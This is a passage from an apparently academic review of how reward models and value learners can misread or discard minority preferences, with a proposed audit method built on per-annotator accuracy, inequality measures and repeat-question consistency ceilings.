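The researchers had assigned every preference in that study, and all of them were common sense: keep coffee away from electronics, a lit candle away from paper, a bowling ball away from glass. They acknowledge that FLEX "breaks down for personal or counterintuitive" preferences because it relies on the language model's common sense, which is a serious limit for people whose concerns the designers overlooked. The person with a severe apple allergy, whom the robot of Merker and colleagues would never have asked about the apple, can bring it up herself with FLEX.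 But the language model might broaden her remark to all food, or delete the feature when she next corrects something unrelated. FLEX also ignores what a correction implies about strength, so it can't learn from "stay even further away" how much further to stay.

Two other methods require less than a full explanation. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), the person moves an object while the robot's path stays fixed, so only the moved object can explain the correction. This should reduce misreading, since an ordinary push changes many features at once, but it suits only concerns tied to an object. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, people say which features made them prefer an option. Cleo could answer that neither speed nor cost affected her preference, which would correct the learner's mistake. The learner also draws conclusions from what people leave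 out. If someone says she likes a mushroom for its colour and shape, she may not care about its weight, or she may have mentioned only her two main reasons.

### Finding criteria that nobody listed

A chatbot developer can't ask every annotator to teach it features, but it may already have hundreds of thousands of comparisons. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) look for the criteria behind these comparisons without specifying any in advance.

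The researchers first convert each answer in a pair into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks such lists into a few recognisable parts, learns 32 features from these differences, with about four active for any pair. A language model then describes each feature in words, based on five pairs in which it is strong. They keep only descriptions that predict where the feature appears in other pairs. Finally, they estimate how much each feature raises or lowers an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

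On average across the tested datasets, these features captured 67% of a conventional reward model's improvement over guessing. One dataset, Community Alignment, also included some annotators' written reasons, which the method never used. A language model judged that 60.4% of 5,000 reasons matched at least one of the active features, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. Many of the unmatched reasons were probably too short or vague to match anything. The rest are a good place to look for concerns that the comparisons alone did not reveal.

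The method can expose a misreading of the data before anyone trains a reward model on it. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. Three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to the environment seemed an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was irrelevant to those questions. A reward model trained on the same data could easily learn that people dislike the topic, and penalise it even when users ask about it.

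No method of this kind can find a concern if the answers never differ on it. Movva and colleagues compared two datasets whose annotators received the same instructions. The answers in PRISM came from 21 language models and differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model refused. In Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers meant to reflect different values, and these differed much more in content.

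A dataset with only 32 features is also likely to leave out rare concerns. The least common feature among the published examples occurred in 4% of pairs. A need that affects one question in a thousand would probably not get its own feature.

Naming a feature makes it easier to suppress as well as to protect. On the voting website LMArena, people tended to choose harmful answers over refusals. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on 1,000 such comparisons, which raised a reward model's accuracy on safety questions from 8.9% to 46.2% without harming its other abilities. Few would object to that change, but a developer could reverse labels in the same way to suppress an unpopular minority concern.

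Findeis et al. (2025), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, compress comparisons into a short list of written principles and suggest that such lists could help adapt models to individuals or groups. Movva and colleagues compared this method with their own and found that theirs identified more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences.

People who lack a concept for their experience may not know what to write in an open comment box. Turgut (2025), in *Incorporating User Feedback into Post-Training LLM Improvement to Promote Hermeneutical Justice*, designed a form for this situation. It starts with questions that lead a user to compare a chatbot's answer with her own experience, then offers categories of inaccuracy, including "other". She can select the passage that bothers her and rewrite it, or link to a better source. In a trial with eight people with ADHD, the form produced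 more concrete and precise feedback than one modelled on current feedback forms. No model was trained on the responses, so we don't yet know whether such feedback improves answers. The form is still one of the few remedies for what Goetze calls effacement, where even the person affected has no concept for her experience.

### Reward models for particular groups

Comparisons that a data cleaner would delete can also be used to train a separate model. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model for each of seven countries: Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. The method starts from a "global" reward model trained on broad data, and uses it to score comparisons that people in each country had made for PRISM. The basic version keeps only the comparisons on which the global model disagrees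 with the person, whereas ordinary cleaning would keep those on which it agrees.

They then reduce the weight of the strongest disagreements:

weight = min(1, exp((r_chosen − r_rejected) / T))

Here r_chosen and r_rejected are the global model's scores for the answers the person chose and rejected, and T controls how sharply the weight falls. (Oh and colleagues write β for T, but this β is not situational confidence.) Suppose T is 1 and the global model gives a 20% probability to the person choosing the route with lifts. That choice passes the filter with a weight of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. If the global model gave it only 2%, the weight would be about 0.02, and the concern behind the choice would count for much less.

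Oh and colleagues tested this with two global models, OpenAssistant and the larger Tülu 3. The table gives average accuracy across the seven countries, in per cent. "Disagreements" are the test comparisons that the global model gets wrong.

| Training | OpenAssistant, all comparisons | OpenAssistant, disagreements | Tülu 3, all comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (global model) | 58.6 | 0 | 62.6 |
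| Ordinary fine-tuning on the country's data | 62.1 | 27.4 | 62.9 |
| Filter only | 46.9 | 63.0 | 39.1 |
| Weights only | 61.1 | 18.2 | 63.0 |
| Filter and weights | 62.7 | 40.6 | 61.4 |
| Filter and weights, tuned | 63.4 | 28.7 | 61.8 |

A model trained only on disagreements does badly overall, perhaps because it learns to reverse the global model's predictions even where they match the country's preferences. Adding the weights corrects this. The tuned OpenAssistant model has the best overall accuracy by a small margin, but it gets only 28.7% of the disagreements right, barely more than ordinary fine-tuning.

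Oh and colleagues regard high accuracy on the disagreements as a possible sign of bias, with some reason. The choices to which the global model gave the lowest probability included answers containing stray computer code and foul language. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that a strong disagreement may be an error or a real cultural difference. A low β is ambiguous in the same way, and their method also responds by discounting.

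The abstract overstates the method's data efficiency when it says the method is up to 280% more data-efficient than fine-tuning on all the data. According to the full text, the filter leaves about a half or a third of the data, "achieving 170% - 280% data efficiency", which means the method is 1.7 to 2.8 times as efficient, or 70% to 180% more efficient. The higher figure appears to come from Tülu 3, for which about a third of the data remained and filtering with weights did worse on average than ordinary fine-tuning. The filter runs only after people have made all the comparisons, so it reduces the training data but saves annotators no time.

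A second test compared the models' scores with national survey answers in only four countries, which Oh and colleagues had picked because the method did best there on PRISM. Average similarity rose from 83.0 to 89.7 out of 100, though Australia's score fell slightly.

Country models mainly help people who would otherwise be outvoted or whose choices would be discarded during data cleaning. They do little to prevent misreading, because a comparison doesn't record the reason for a choice. A majority can also still outvote others within a country, and Oh and colleagues warn that national averages can hide such minorities. They also warn that all their data are in English, including the data from Chile and Mexico.

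### Distributional and personalised reward models

A distributional reward model, like the one Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed, gives each answer a range of scores, which can stop developers from treating a contested answer as settled. But it doesn't give the learner the concept it lacks or identify who holds which view.

Oh and colleagues describe two personalised models, which try to learn each user's preferences. PAL represents a user as a mixture of a few typical profiles learned from data, so it can place a new user from a handful of choices. VPL condenses a user's preferences into a set of hidden numbers. Oh and colleagues point out that tests of such methods have mostly used artificial data or preferences between images, and have reported averages over users, which don't show how well the methods work for any particular population.

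Either kind can stop the majority from outvoting someone, but a mixture of profiles is still a limited hypothesis space. If the travel assistant had learned one profile for people who want fast trips and another for people who want cheap ones, its personal model of Cleo would wrongly describe her as mostly the second.

Movva and colleagues tried a more cautious version that personalises only chosen features. In the Community Alignment dataset, annotators generally preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Learning each annotator's weight for this feature from up to 16 of her conversations improved a standard measure of prediction by up to 1.1%. The gain is small, but users can see what the system has learned about them, and developers can exclude political views. The method works only for features already on its list.

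Putting information about the user into the chatbot's input avoids fixed profiles. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* notes that this requires no change to the model. A user who writes once that she can't climb stairs supplies both the concept and the reason for it. This addresses both discarding and misreading, provided the model can infer what this means for a hospital appointment. The same paper cites improvements of 15–30% from personalisation on LaMP, a collection of personalised language tasks.

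### The costs of asking people to explain

Nearly all these remedies require the people the system has failed to do the explaining. Someone whose wishes match the robot's original features doesn't have to teach it anything, but someone with three unusual needs has to provide thirty traces. Turgut's form relies on ordinary users, who would presumably be unpaid.

Chen, Chang and colleagues call this kind of effort hermeneutical labour in *Surfacing and Applying Meaning* (2026). They interviewed ten LGBTQ+ people in Taiwan about hostile posts on social media, and worked with members of the community to design a chatbot that retrieves relevant material and helps users interpret a post or write a reply. In sessions with 11 participants, the chatbot reduced the effort of dealing with hostility. Participants wanted it to work with them rather than speak for them. A similar assistant might help people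 explain a missing feature to a value learner, though they would still have to do the explaining themselves.

Group models have a different drawback, which is that people must reveal which group they belong to. Country is a fairly harmless label, although Oh and colleagues warn that models steered to a country's preferences could also produce propaganda tailored to it. Labels for disability or sexual orientation are riskier. Chen and colleagues cite surveys of young gay and bisexual men in Taiwan in which 60.3% reported harassment offline and 34.4% online, and they describe strategic invisibility as a way some queer people survive. A reward model that serves people well only if they declare their orientation would be of little use to those who most need to hide it. Asking people what they need reveals less. For example, someone can tell a route planner that they want lifts without giving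 the reason.

Explanations can also lose their meaning when they are converted into input for the model. Ajmani, Bhatt and DeVito (2025), in *Moving Towards Epistemic Autonomy*, argue that researchers devalue a community's concepts by translating them poorly into academic terms, and that they should start from the community's own vocabulary. They support this with stories from the lives of two trans women, which illustrate the harm but don't show how common it is.

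The worry applies to any method in which a language model names the features. Suppose disabled annotators keep rejecting stories they call "inspiration porn". A language model that sees five examples might describe the feature as "uplifting stories about overcoming adversity". This description could pass the statistical check because it would predict fairly well which stories the annotators reject. But a developer who read it might conclude that disabled people dislike cheerful stories, and a reward model that used it would penalise a funny story by a disabled comedian. Showing the description to the annotators before using it would probably catch the mistake, but would give them more work.

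Personalisation doesn't help when one decision applies to everyone. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* proposes keeping certain safety limits the same for all users, but argues that personalisation otherwise improves service for minorities without making service worse for the majority. This is plausible for a chatbot that answers each person separately. It fails for a robot in a shared kitchen, where one person wants the cups carried low and another wants them out of a toddler's reach. Likewise, a moderator's decision to remove or keep a post containing a reclaimed slur applies to every user.

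## How to audit a learner for people it ignores

An auditor has to notice that a learner lacks a concept before anyone can supply it, and average accuracy is a poor guide. If a reward model correctly predicts 90% of the choices made by nine out of ten annotators but only 62% of the tenth's, its overall accuracy is still 87%. The auditor has to check accuracy for each person, find the people whose choices the model predicts badly, and work out why.

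### The records an auditor needs

The audit starts with the input as it was before any filtering or weighting. Each annotator needs a code that stays the same from task to task without revealing her name. Without such codes, an auditor can't tell whether ten unusual choices came from ten people or from one. Many well-known datasets lack them. *From Efficiency to Equity*, by Gowaikar, Berard and colleagues, lists Safe RLHF, Helpful and Harmless, WebGPT, ImageReward and AVA.

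The auditor also needs any data the project discarded. Projects regularly lose this data, as Fleisig and colleagues found when they asked other researchers for the responses those researchers had removed as spam.

A useful log would contain:

- every choice, rating, comment and blank, with the annotator's code and the time
- the exact question, the guidelines in force and the order in which the options appeared
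- each annotator's competence score or β, and the weight her input received in training
- every answer that a filter deleted or a cleaner reversed, and the rule it applied
- how the project recruited and screened people, including how many it turned away.

For a robot, the equivalent is a record of each push, the β the robot estimated from it, and what the robot did next.

Some of what an auditor needs is in company documents rather than in the data. Chalkidis asks ten questions of these documents, including who chose the objectives, which objective takes priority when two conflict, and how the company selected its prompts. If the guidelines rank speed above accessibility, the auditor may find the cause there before examining any choices.

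Gowaikar and colleagues want developers to publish anonymous identifiers. This would help outsiders, but a long record of someone's choices can reveal who she is even without her name, especially if her needs are rare. For sensitive data, letting auditors work inside the company's systems may be safer than giving them a copy.

### Comparing people and groups

With these records, the auditor can follow each person's input through the pipeline. Suppose a woman made 200 comparisons. A data cleaner deleted 40 of them, and a low competence score halved the weight of the rest, so she contributed the equivalent of 80. The auditor can calculate the same figure for everyone and compare groups. Competence scores and β are worth comparing separately, and some methods now produce both at once. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Agarwal, Shejole and colleagues, 2026) uses the noisy-choice rule to model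 each annotator's competence while learning the reward. Unusually low scores for a group don't prove injustice, but they are a reason to investigate how the learner treats that group.

The next measure is held-out accuracy, which is how often the model correctly predicts choices it did not see in training. *PEBS* (2026) points out that pooling many annotators' choices produces a reward model that fits the average rater but may not match any actual person. Personalised models can also fail some people more than others. *PAFO* (2026) reports user-by-user accuracy for three such models, and on one dataset all three were substantially less accurate for people with minority preference styles than for people with majority styles. These groups were defined by preferences, so an auditor who compared only men with women, or old with young, could have missed the gap.

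An accurate reward model doesn't guarantee that the chatbot trained on it serves people well. *PEBS* cites a 2025 study that used a benchmark of personal preferences to compare reward models' accuracy with that of the systems trained on them. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.08 to 0.31, where 1 means that the rankings match exactly. The auditor should therefore also ask people to judge the chatbot's answers.

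### Measuring inequality between users

Gowaikar and colleagues offer the most direct published attempt at this part of the audit. They calculate a model's error separately for each user and then apply measures that economists use for inequality of income. The simplest is the gap between the best-served and worst-served users. The Kuznets ratio compares the top and bottom fifths, and the Atkinson index can be set to focus on one end of the range. The Gini coefficient uses everybody:

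G = (average gap between two users) / (2 × average across users)

The Gini coefficient is zero when the model does equally well for everyone. Otherwise, its size depends on whether the auditor calculates it from errors or accuracies, so auditors should state which they used. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time for half the users and 62% of the time for the other half. The average gap between two users is 14 points by either measure, but the Gini coefficient is 0.29 for errors, which average 24%, and only 0.09 for accuracies, which average 76%.

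The tests used three datasets. Pick-a-Pic contains people's choices between AI-generated images. AI-EDI-Space contains 19,990 comparisons of Montreal street views, made by 22 people chosen for their diversity. They compared the views on 35 criteria, such as how welcoming or oppressive a place looks. Jester contains ratings of 100 jokes, and the tests used ratings from 1,000 people who had rated every joke, selected so that their tastes differed as much as possible.

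| Data and method | Average across users | Largest gap between two users | Standard deviation | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic, all users | 60.0% accuracy | 100 points | 29.3 | 0.14 |
| Pick-a-Pic, users with over 20 test choices | 65.4% accuracy | 92 points | 18.5 | 0.08 |
| AI-EDI-Space, normalised scores | 51.1% accuracy | 6.6 points | 1.7 | 0.009 |
| Jester, normalised scores | 0.27 squared error | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
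| Jester, Mehestan scaling | 0.89 squared error | 2.19 | 0.34 | 0.10 |

(The Pick-a-Pic rows are for PickScore, a model trained on that dataset, and for users who also appear in its training data. The Gini values look like about half of what the formula would give for these standard deviations, perhaps because the calculation counted each pair of users once instead of twice. They are safer to compare with one another than with figures from other studies.)

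A gap of 100 points between users on Pick-a-Pic can arise from small samples, because a user with one test choice can only score 0% or 100%. Dropping users with few test choices cut the standard deviation from 29.3 to 18.5 points. With more than 20 choices per user, chance alone should produce a standard deviation of no more than about 11 points, so real differences between users must account for most of the remaining variation.

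On AI-EDI-Space, the model performed almost equally across people, but it was barely better than random guessing, which would also perform equally across people. Inequality was higher on the criteria the model predicted best. The model was also more accurate for people who gave cautious scores near zero.

Gowaikar and colleagues tried several ways to reduce inequality. On the street views, none made a clear difference, including giving the model a learned description of each user. On the jokes, a method called Mehestan scaling, which uses everyone's ratings to put individuals' scores on a common scale, lowered the Gini coefficient from 0.14 to 0.10. But the average error more than tripled, and the largest gap between two users rose from 0.76 to 2.19. Part of these increases may come from the rescaling itself, which can change the units of the error. Still, a relative measure like the Gini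 coefficient can improve because the model has become worse for people it used to serve well, so an auditor should always report the worst-served users' accuracy alongside any such measure.

The auditor also needs to ask some questions twice, because none of these measures shows whether a badly predicted person has a concern that the model lacks or is just answering at random.

### The repeat-question test

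Suppose a person answers two-way questions and picks the option she doesn't prefer with probability e, independently each time. Her two answers to a repeated question match if both are right or both are wrong. The share of repeated questions on which she agrees with herself is therefore

r = (1 − e)² + e²

A model that knew her preferences perfectly would predict her answers with accuracy a = 1 − e, since it could not foresee her slips. Replacing e with 1 − a and rearranging gives

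2r − 1 = (2a − 1)²

a = (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2

A person's consistency limits how accurately any model can predict her answers. If she gives the same answer both times to 90% of repeated questions, the ceiling is (1 + √0.8) / 2, or 94.7%. It is higher than 90% because a slip in either of her answers breaks the match, whereas the model's prediction is compared with only one answer.

The auditor can now compare two groups with the same level of noise:

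| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with themselves | 90% | 90% |
| Best attainable accuracy | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| Model's accuracy | 90% | 62% |
| Shortfall | 4.7 points | 32.7 points |
| Questions on which people contradict the model both times | 5% | 33% |

The last row is calculated directly from the recorded answers. People in group B contradict the model in 38% of their answers. On 10% of questions they give one answer each way, which accounts for five of those 38 percentage points, so they must contradict the model both times on another 33% of questions. If noise alone explained the 62% accuracy, they would give the same answer twice on only about 53% of repeated questions, barely more than the 50% expected from random answers.

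This method is a proposal for auditing reward models, but its parts have published precedents. *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency* (Birnbaum and Bahra, 2012) gives the algebra for gambling choices. People with an error rate of e reverse their choices at a rate of 2e(1 − e), so 32% reversals imply an error rate of 20%.

They also give an example of two imaginary people who seem about equally unreliable. Jane and Joe each face two similar problems in each of 20 rounds, and in every problem one gamble is plainly better than the other. Jane picks the worse gamble 13 times out of 40, and Joe does so 12 times. In nine rounds, Jane picks the better gamble once and the worse gamble once, which implies an error rate of 34%. At that rate she should pick the worse gamble both times in about two rounds, and she does. Joe splits his answers this way in only four rounds, which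 implies an error rate of 11%. He should then almost never make two errors in the same round, but he does so in four rounds. Jane's choices are consistent with slips, while Joe seems to have actually preferred the worse gamble some of the time. An auditor can run the same calculation on annotators by counting answers that contradict the model instead of choices of the worse gamble.

The closest precedent for the comparison with a model's accuracy is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The researchers interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, gave them surveys, and had a language model imitate each person. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, the model matched people's answers 72.8% of the time when it had both the interviews and the surveys.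 When participants answered again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset for building similar simulations, reports average agreement of 81.7% across 17 tasks.

Recommender-system researchers have a similar idea called the "magic barrier", the point where users' own inconsistency stops predictions from improving. *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (2017) shows that systems near the barrier are hard to tell apart, because their ranking can change when the same users rate the same items again. Likewise, a shortfall of two or three points is not worth much attention.

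Annotation projects seldom collect the data for such a test. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) argues that projects should measure annotators' agreement with themselves as well as with each other, and its systematic review found that few report self-agreement.

### What can distort the ceiling

Errors are rarely equally likely on every question. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people up to ten times over two weeks which of two patients should receive a kidney. They measured stability as the share of a person's answers that matched her own more frequent choice. In their second study, with 52 people in the analysis, stability was 99% or higher on three easy cases and 86–88% on three contested ones. (These figures are not the r of the formula. For a person who is 86% stable, two answers would agree only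 about 76% of the time.)

When error rates vary like this, the formula gives an upper bound. Suppose a person answers 80% of questions without error and tosses a coin for the other 20%. She agrees with herself on 90% of repeats, but the best attainable accuracy is 90%, not 94.7%. This is the most extreme case, so for independent answers the true ceiling lies between r and the formula's figure. In the example, group A's shortfall could be anywhere from zero to 4.7 points and group B's from 28 to 32.7, so only group B's clearly needs an explanation. Park and colleagues' use of plain self-agreement as a benchmark is therefore conservative, since a perfect model might do better.

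The repeated questions should also be the kind the model gets wrong, because almost everyone will look consistent if the auditor repeats only easy ones. Spending longer on a question doesn't guarantee a stable answer. On Boerstler and colleagues' contested cases, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, which suggests that they found those decisions hard.

People may also remember their earlier answers. This makes them look more consistent than they are, which raises the ceiling and exaggerates the shortfall. Birnbaum and Bahra put many other choices between repeats, at least 107 in their second study. Boerstler and colleagues swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the order of their characteristics so that fewer people would recognise a repeated case. Waiting longer reduces the effect of memory but gives people time to change their minds. Birnbaum and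 Bahra treat reversals within one block of trials as error and allow for real changes in preference between blocks. An auditor could repeat some questions within a session and others weeks later.

Shuffling the options also helps the auditor detect fixed habits. Someone who always clicks on the left-hand answer agrees with herself every time if the order never changes, so the formula would give her a ceiling of 100%. With a random order, she agrees with herself half the time and the ceiling drops to 50%. If the auditor always reverses the order on the second showing, she never agrees with herself. An agreement rate clearly below 50% is a sign of such a habit, and the formula doesn't apply. Shuffling won't expose a spammer who always clicks on the option containing the word "safe". To catch her, the auditor needs some questions with an obvious answer, like the ones in the kidney study where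 a transplant would shorten the patient's life.

Small samples can mislead as well. With 200 independent choices, an accuracy of 62% has a margin of error of about 7 points. If ten people made 20 choices each, the margin is wider because one person's choices resemble each other. Even a correlation of 0.1 between them would widen it to about 11 points. The estimate of r is also uncertain. If people agree with themselves on 90 of 100 independent repeats, the formula's ceiling could plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 98%. These errors would not explain Group B's shortfall, but they might explain a shortfall of ten points.

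Groups can differ in how consistently they answer, so the auditor should estimate r for each group. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that simulations were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views, and called this representation bias. Park and colleagues found gaps of 2.7 points by education and 2.6 by income in their best simulations, but the participants' own consistency also differed by 3.5 points by education and 3.9 by income. Some of what looks like bias in a model may come from these differences in consistency. The comparison is only suggestive, because each figure is the gap between the best and worst groups, and the group simulated least accurately may not be the one that answered least consistently.

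### Why an auditor shouldn't just remove inconsistent people

After using the repeat-question test, a project might be tempted to filter people by how consistently they answer instead of by how often they agree with others. This would be fairer to a consistent minority, but it could still distort the data.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for inconsistency in two datasets where the same person had rated identical or similar material more than once. Two annotators' ratings were too inconsistent to be much use for training a reward model. One rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The other gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version of it.

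In the dataset about harm, however, the less consistent annotators also gave lower ratings, by an average of 13 points out of 100. Removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is directionally biased and say it is still unclear whether filtering on it improves reward models. Part of the pattern may come from the scale, since a person who rates almost everything at 100 has little room to contradict herself. The prompts in this dataset were also similar rather than identical, so some differences in ratings may have been deliberate. It seems wiser to use self-agreement to interpret a model's errors than to decide whose answers to keep.

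They also found that demographic, political and psychological traits predicted hardly any of the inconsistency, although they could not rule out small effects. If this holds more widely, noise is unlikely to explain a gap as large as group B's.

### Reading people's reasons

A large shortfall shows that people's choices follow a stable pattern that the model doesn't predict, but not why. They may have a concern that the model can't represent, or one that other people's choices outweighed in training. They may also be repeating the same mistake, and their behaviour alone can't rule that out.

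Annotators may also disagree because they understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give an example in which annotators are asked which answer is more "helpful", and one takes this to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Each could answer consistently, so repeating questions would not reveal the difference. A clearer question would be the remedy here, whereas a real difference in values might call for personalisation. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators about how they interpret the criteria and checking statistically whether a question works differently in different groups.

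The auditor should therefore show people some of the choices on which they contradicted the model twice, and ask why they made them. Mixing in choices that the model predicted correctly helps keep people from feeling they have to defend themselves. Preferably, the person reading the reasons should not know which choices the model predicted correctly.

*VariErr NLI* (2024) offers a way to separate mistakes from meaningful choices. Four annotators labelled 500 items on whether one sentence follows from another, and explained their labels. They later judged whether their own and their peers' labels and explanations made sense. Annotators identified errors in their own work on 37.6% of items, so people do seem to admit mistakes when asked, while peers rejected something on 51.6%. The peer figure may be higher because peers caught errors that the original annotators missed, or because they rejected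 some reasonable readings. An auditor looking for concerns that most people don't share should give more weight to the self-checks.

### Testing a candidate feature

Suppose several people in group B explain that they can't use stairs. The auditor adds a feature for lifts, retrains the model, and tests it on new choices by people whose data weren't used to find the feature. If the model's accuracy for group B rises from 62% to 88%, the feature has recovered 26 of the roughly 33 missing percentage points. The auditor should also check that accuracy for group A has not fallen.

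Adding a feature makes a model more flexible, which can improve it even if the feature is irrelevant, so the test needs a control. The auditor could shuffle the new feature's values randomly among the routes and retrain. If the shuffled feature helps as much as the real one, lifts don't explain the improvement. Testing on new data matters because an auditor may try many features. With 20 useless features and the usual 5% significance threshold, the chance that at least one appears to help is about 64%.

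Park and colleagues found that extra information about people improved a language model's predictions of their survey answers, but not of their choices in games where they divided real money. With only demographic details, the model matched 60.4% of survey answers, hardly better than giving everyone the most common answer (59.3%). Adding interviews and surveys raised this to 72.8%, closing about two-thirds of the gap to participants' agreement with their own earlier answers. In the games, the average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with interviews and surveys, against 0.21 for people's own repeated choices. If adding a candidate feature doesn't improve predictions, the auditor should conclude only that this explanation was wrong or the feature was badly built, and that the shortfall still needs explaining.

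Even if adding the feature helps, the model may already have been able to represent the concept. To check, developers can train the model without the feature on these people's choices alone. If it then predicts them well, the developers need to change how they combine people's choices, because a new feature would leave the underlying problem in place.

### People the audit never sees

An audit of existing records can't measure how well a model serves people who are missing from those records. If nobody in the annotator pool is deaf, the auditor can't calculate the model's accuracy for deaf people. Annotator pools leave out many kinds of people, so an auditor should compare the pool with the people who will use the system, then recruit some of those who are missing. User complaints may also help, though they come only from people who kept using the system long enough to complain.

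An auditor can look for groups that nobody thought to define by examining residuals, the differences between what the model predicted and what each person chose. Suppose two people each contradict the model on 38% of questions. If their reasons are unrelated, they should both contradict it on about 14% of questions (0.38 × 0.38). If they share an unmodelled need and have the noise level of the earlier example, they will both contradict it on about 33%. By grouping people who contradict the model on the same questions, the auditor may find those who can't use stairs, even if the auditor never asked about disability.

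This works only if people answer many of the same questions. In most projects each question goes to only a few annotators, so the auditor may have to give everyone a common set of questions. Answers to some questions are hard to predict for everyone, so the auditor should subtract the average residual on each question before comparing people. Sometimes a group will consist of spammers who always give the same answer, so it needs the same checks as any other group. If a group still appears on new questions, the project could use it in a model like that of Ivey and colleagues, which estimates a separate true label for each group.

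### Concerns that the model misreads

The hardest failure to find is a misreading that leaves accuracy high. Group A, whose shortfall was less than five points, could be an example. Suppose its members care only about lifts, but the model infers that they care only about making fewer train changes. On 95% of the questions in the dataset, the route with lifts is also the one with fewer changes. At the example's noise level, the model would predict 90% of their choices correctly despite being wrong about the reason for them.

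The auditor can expose this with questions where the two features favour different answers, such as a choice between a direct route with stairs and a route with lifts and one change. If group A cares about lifts, the model will be right on only about 5% of these questions, compared with about 95% for a model that had learned what the group cares about. The difference is so large that even 20 well-chosen questions could show which kind of model the auditor has.

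The kidney study's design shows how to produce many such questions. Most of its cases combined the patients' characteristics at random, so a patient who had waited a long time was no more likely than anyone else to have elderly dependents. Boerstler and colleagues did this to study people's choices, but random combinations also stop a learner from mistaking one characteristic for another. For a chatbot, an auditor could take pairs of real answers and rewrite them so that only one property changes at a time. Some random combinations will be impossible, and people may respond to them strangely, so the auditor should leave those out.

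Planned questions can only separate features that somebody has listed. If lifts are neither in the model nor on the auditor's list, no planned question will separate them from the number of changes. The auditor can get ideas for missing features from people's written reasons and from the system's behaviour after training. A route planner rewarded for avoiding changes will start to recommend direct routes with stairs, which may have been rare in the original data. The auditor should therefore keep collecting people's choices between the trained system's answers. If the model's accuracy for some group falls sharply on these new choices, the most likely reason is that the model relied on a correlation that broke when the system was trained to score well on the model.
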